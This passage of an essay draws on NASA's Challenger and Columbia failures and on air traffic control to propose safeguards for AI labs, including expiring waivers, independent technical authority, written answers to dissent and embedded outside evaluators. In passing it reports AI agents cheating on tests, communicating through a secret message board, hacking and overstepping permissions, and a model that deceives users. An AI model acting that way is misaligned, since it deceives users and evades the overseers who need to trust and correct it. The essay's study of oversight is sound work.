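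So the letter shows that many senior people at the labs are worried, but not what the typical employee thinks. The signatories were self-selected, and some worried colleagues may not have wanted to sign or may have disliked the idea of government involvement. People with very different fears could also agree to the wording, since they only had to believe that the world might someday need to buy time.

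The letter is more revealing about competition, saying that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which leaders agree that a slowdown may be necessary but no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. If a chief executive signs such a statement, personal concern is evidently not enough to determine how fast the company moves.

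Some comments published with the signatures go further. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that across the industry safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". These descriptions resemble Vaughan's culture of production, but NASA's engineers hardly noticed the pressure, while Hadfield and Atwood complain about it. Noticing the pressure might help them resist it, or it might give them an explanation for not resisting.

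The letter cannot show how anyone decides about a particular model. Someone could sign it and the next day approve a model that deceives users slightly more than the last one, without feeling any contradiction, because the letter is about the speed of the whole industry. It also doesn't show whether the staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June signed it. If they did, they may have been just as worried when they let the test continue.

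### Keeping the first limit in view

An easy remedy for a limit that keeps moving is to put the original standard on every request for an exception, beside the last exception and the new one. A reviewer at the hypothetical lab would then have compared the new figure of 76 overrides with the original limit of 20, as well as with the last exception of 61.

NASA's records made this kind of comparison difficult for foam strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the main problem-reporting database included only the strikes that managers had declared in-flight anomalies. When managers stopped making that declaration, the strikes no longer appeared in the data that someone might have used to challenge the decision.

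The evidence for this safeguard is indirect, since it comes from cases where nobody used it. It also has a drawback, because original standards can be wrong. The shuttle's tank was supposed to shed no debris, but it always did, and people soon stop taking a limit seriously if every flight breaks it. An organization needs a way to change a bad standard, preferably in a separate decision when no launch depends on the answer. A lab would also have to pay to keep its old tests and run them on both old and new models.

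### Waivers that expire

An exception with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. Such a rule would have helped NASA. In 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 items in its two most serious hazard categories, and 3,233 of them, about three-quarters, had waivers. According to the Board, more than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

Renewing every waiver each year would have meant about 13 decisions each working day, and nobody working at that rate will think hard about many of them. The rule would have been practical only if NASA had first fixed or redesigned enough parts to shorten the list.

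An expiry date on a waiver is useful only if renewal is harder than the first approval. Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint on the booster O-rings each covered one flight, but he renewed the exception six times in a row. NASA could have required new evidence for each renewal, or sent the third one to the next level of management. Under the second rule, Arnold Aldrich would have heard about the constraint before the accident.

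### Requiring proof of safety

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that organizations doing dangerous work must prove an operation safe before they proceed. It imagined a manager responding to the foam strike by saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody could have done so without photographs, so the engineers would have gotten the pictures they were asking for.

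Barkett and colleagues want labs to apply this rule to staged model releases. A lab would move to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety, and someone independent of the people who want to ship could halt the release. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts assigns the burden of proof the same way.

However, NASA already had a rule like this for most of the O-ring history. People who must produce a proof before they can launch will usually produce one. Thiokol had to defend its readiness before every flight, and it became good at it. In 1988 a committee reviewing NASA's risk management found that the written reasons for keeping dangerous parts seemed biased towards proving the design safe, sometimes ignoring significant evidence against it.

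*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) explains why NASA's adversarial reviews, which were meant to catch bad arguments, often had the opposite effect. When reviewers found a technical problem at one level, engineers fixed it before the next review, so the case for flying gained supporting data at each level. A top-level reviewer therefore needs to see the objections raised at lower levels, including those engineers think they have answered.

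Proof can also require a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something harmful in fewer than one run in 100,000, a lab needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the runs have to resemble real use. That many runs may be practical for a short question, but much less so for a task that takes the model a day. For rare and serious failures, a lab will have to rely partly on arguments about how the model works, and people can talk themselves into accepting weak arguments.

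### NASA's independent technical authority

The Board's main remedy was to take these judgments away from the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte told the journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board recommended a technical authority that would set engineering standards, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

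Such a body might well have saved Columbia. Under the Board's plan, the shuttle programme's managers could not have decided on their own that the foam loss of October 2002 was not an anomaly.

The Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, worried about how long any reform would last. He told a House hearing that NASA needed a process that would still work in a year or 18 months, "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed", without top managers stepping in. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that House members also looked for models outside NASA and heard from the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

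NASA did create an independent technical authority, but as a virtual organization, in which designated people held authority over particular technical matters. An outside task group checked whether NASA was ready to fly again. In a status report that SpaceRef published, the group cited the new authority and concluded that NASA had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations.

When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again, but this time it missed the orbiter. NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, and its chief engineer then moved technical authority, which had been independent for only one shuttle flight, into the agency's existing engineering organizations.

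A decent argument for the change is that an authority separate from the engineers who know the hardware depends on them for facts, and this dependence had already weakened NASA's safety staff. But the change also left technical judgments with people who worked closely with those responsible for the schedule.

The next launch tested the new arrangement. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against flying until NASA had redesigned another area of foam. Griffin heard their case and decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. The crew came home safely.

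The dissent did not stop the flight, but NASA handled it far better than in 1986. The objectors held senior positions, and the man who overruled them knew exactly what they thought and openly accepted the risk. This looks more like a deliberate gamble than normalization of deviance. A technical authority can keep leaders from sliding into a risk without noticing, but unless it has the final word, leaders can still choose to take that risk.

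NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but that is too few to show that the reforms worked. The record is compatible with a loss rate as high as 12.7 percent per mission.

OpenAI lets senior leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which is closer to the arrangement Griffin adopted than to the one the Board wanted. Barkett and colleagues would give a lab's safety staff the power to delay a release without being overruled by the managers in charge of shipping it. However, a cautious group with no responsibility for income could block useful products for poor reasons. A lab might reduce that problem by letting its board of directors overrule the group in writing.

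### Written answers to dissent

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers at two NASA centres exchanged worried emails about the foam strike, but none reached the mission managers. Those managers heard a three-minute version of the engineers' 40-minute briefing on the damage.

Barkett and colleagues want labs to record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. People find it harder to fudge an answer they have to sign. This rule would at least have forced someone at Marshall to reply to the early memos about the booster joint.

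But a reply may not change anything. When OpenAI employees warned about monitoring, executives replied only by citing the need for speed. The employees needed someone who wasn't also responsible for releasing the models on time to judge their warning.

Written dissent also identifies the dissenter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle staff seldom used formal hazard reports and that managers sometimes disregarded calls for a safety time-out. To protect people who report problems, American aviation has an anonymous, no-fault reporting system, which Barkett and colleagues suggest copying. In a small research team, though, colleagues could probably guess who wrote a detailed report.

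### Imagining the failure in advance

In a pre-mortem, a team about to launch imagines that the launch has ended in disaster and writes down how it happened. The exercise takes only an hour or two. During that time, finding faults is part of everyone's job, so a junior person can describe a danger without seeming disloyal.

A pre-mortem would also have helped Boisjoly make his argument. He could not quantify his concern about the cold, but he would have needed only a believable account of how the launch could fail, and his was essentially correct.

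Experiments on exercises like the pre-mortem suggest that people think of more reasons for an event when they imagine that it has already happened. This doesn't show that they think of the right reasons, or that anyone acts on them. Thiokol's engineers had already imagined the failure, so a pre-mortem would have helped them only if NASA had also had a rule for handling a serious danger that nobody could quantify.

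### Making near misses visible

An organization could also require incident reports to state how close an event came to causing harm and how much luck was involved. The near-miss experiments found that people become more careful when they see an event as a disaster that almost happened. After the cold flight of January 1985, NASA could have written on its summary chart that a single rubber ring had protected the crew, instead of citing "redundancy".

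If a safety office describes every fault this way, managers may stop believing it. The descriptions also have to reach someone who can fix the cause, and in American air traffic control this has gone badly wrong.

### Air traffic control and the Washington collision

After years of studying failure, Vaughan looked for an organization that mostly avoided it. For *Dead Reckoning* (2021), she observed and interviewed air traffic controllers at four New England facilities between 2000 and 2017. She later compared air traffic control with NASA and argued that both systems were short of money and driven by schedules, but that controllers handled small problems much better.

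Part of the difference is how controllers work. In the traditional control room, they sat side by side and could hear when a colleague was having difficulty. A controller who could not safely accept a plane from a neighbouring area replied "unable", and the neighbour had to hold the plane. Controllers could refuse without first persuading a manager, whereas Boisjoly had to defend his objection to several. The controllers also had a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to help design new technology and procedures.

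In 2004, air traffic controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a large new control room. The wider workstations kept them from hearing each other, and a ring of desks in the middle kept supervisors from reaching them quickly. Controllers and managers treated these problems as defects to repair rather than getting used to them, and eventually split the ring into two smaller ones with more exits and reorganized the airspace.

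Air traffic control is an attractive but limited example. Vaughan chose it partly because of its good record, which is the reverse of choosing NASA because of its accidents. Unlike an engineer with a new rocket or a new AI model, controllers also learn within seconds whether a decision worked, and they do the same kind of task all day with standard aircraft.

Her comparison came out in March 2024. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's route crossed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

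The NTSB also searched existing records of flights near the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

The larger number overstates the danger, because aircraft can safely pass within a mile of each other when their pilots can see each other. The 85 closer encounters are harder to excuse, since they happened about once every two weeks. In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the FAA, which runs air traffic control, for where it had put the route, for not regularly reviewing it, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision. The NTSB also criticised the system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

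This is a serious problem for Vaughan's example, though it does not refute her account of how controllers work. Her fieldwork was in New England, and until that night the controllers and pilots in Washington had kept the aircraft apart. Their skill may have been part of the problem, because each uneventful day on a dangerous route gave the FAA less reason to move it. Vaughan praises local improvisation as a source of resilience, but it can also hide a bad design from the people who could change it.

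The FAA therefore had a detailed record of close encounters and a workforce that cared about safety, but it still left the route in place. Counting near misses will not be enough for a lab either, unless someone is required to act when the count gets too high.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

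The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outsiders like these could address structural secrecy, because they can ask one team about something another team has forgotten to mention. In one small sign that their presence helps, Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident after preparing transcripts to share with METR. Staff may check their own records more carefully when they know someone else is about to read them.

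The terms of the agreements matter a lot. Because of the limits on their investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research learned far more about the agents than about the people who had let them continue. Another narrow scope could have the same effect. Delaying publication by a few weeks is harmless for a historical study but could make a warning useless if the lab releases the model in the meantime. Even a small redaction can matter if it removes the figure readers need to compare a new model with an old one.

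The comparison with bank examiners also makes METR look a little stronger than it is. Examiners work for regulators that can penalise a bank, while METR is a nonprofit whose main power is to publish. It depends on the labs for continued access, which could make its staff reluctant to challenge them over a borderline case.

Assessors could also get used to anomalies. After reading hundreds of transcripts in which a model oversteps its permissions, they may start using the lab's mild word for it, "overeagerness", and be alarmed only by something new. They will have friends at the lab and will know how hard its staff are working.

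Vaughan suggested that NASA place sociologists and anthropologists throughout its offices to report on its culture, and replace them every year so that they would not absorb it. The manager of the space station programme liked the idea and planned a study. He then dropped it because he feared political trouble within the agency if its results conflicted with those of a larger study that headquarters had commissioned.

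Replacing all the assessors every year would take a lot of time at an AI lab, since a new assessor might need months to understand its systems. The lab and its assessors could instead replace a third of the group each year, so that some members always knew where to look and others still found things strange. An assessor outside the lab could also help by reading the original standard and the latest results before hearing the staff's explanation.

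### Can anyone stop for every anomaly?

All of these safeguards face the objection that an organization that stopped for every anomaly would never do anything. *NASA Cultures* summarises La Porte's view that an organization running dangerous technology must care about production as much as safety, and that NASA fails in its mission if the shuttle never launches. Almost every shuttle flight had anomalies, and AI models produce far more.

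Halting can even be dangerous. If an air traffic controller refuses to accept a plane, the neighbouring controller has to keep it circling in airspace that may already be crowded. A lab that stops releasing models may leave its customers with an older model that behaves worse.

An organization can record every anomaly but halt only for those its current explanation did not predict. Before each flight or release, engineers would write down what they expected to see and what result would prove them wrong. Under this rule, O-ring erosion within the predicted range would not have stopped the shuttle, but the nozzle O-ring that eroded by more than twice the predicted amount in April 1985 would have. The first hot gas to get past a field joint's primary seal would also have stopped it, because the existing analysis assumed a working seal. At OpenAI, an agent cheating on a test might not have justified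 a halt in June 2026, but agents using a secret message board would have.

A lab could set the number of false alarms it will tolerate. Suppose it tracks 20 behaviours and halts if any of them falls outside a range that should contain 95 percent of results. Even if nothing is wrong, it can expect one false alarm per release. With a 99.9 percent range, it can expect one every 50 releases, but it will miss more small changes.

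People could cheat this rule by predicting a range so wide that no result would fall outside it, so someone outside the launch team should approve the predictions. Even if everyone followed the rule honestly, it would delay flights. Problems with the O-rings alone would probably have stopped the shuttle several times in its first 24 flights, and the shuttle had thousands of other critical parts. NASA would have flown less often and might have lost some of its funding, though the Challenger accident also grounded the shuttle for 32 months.
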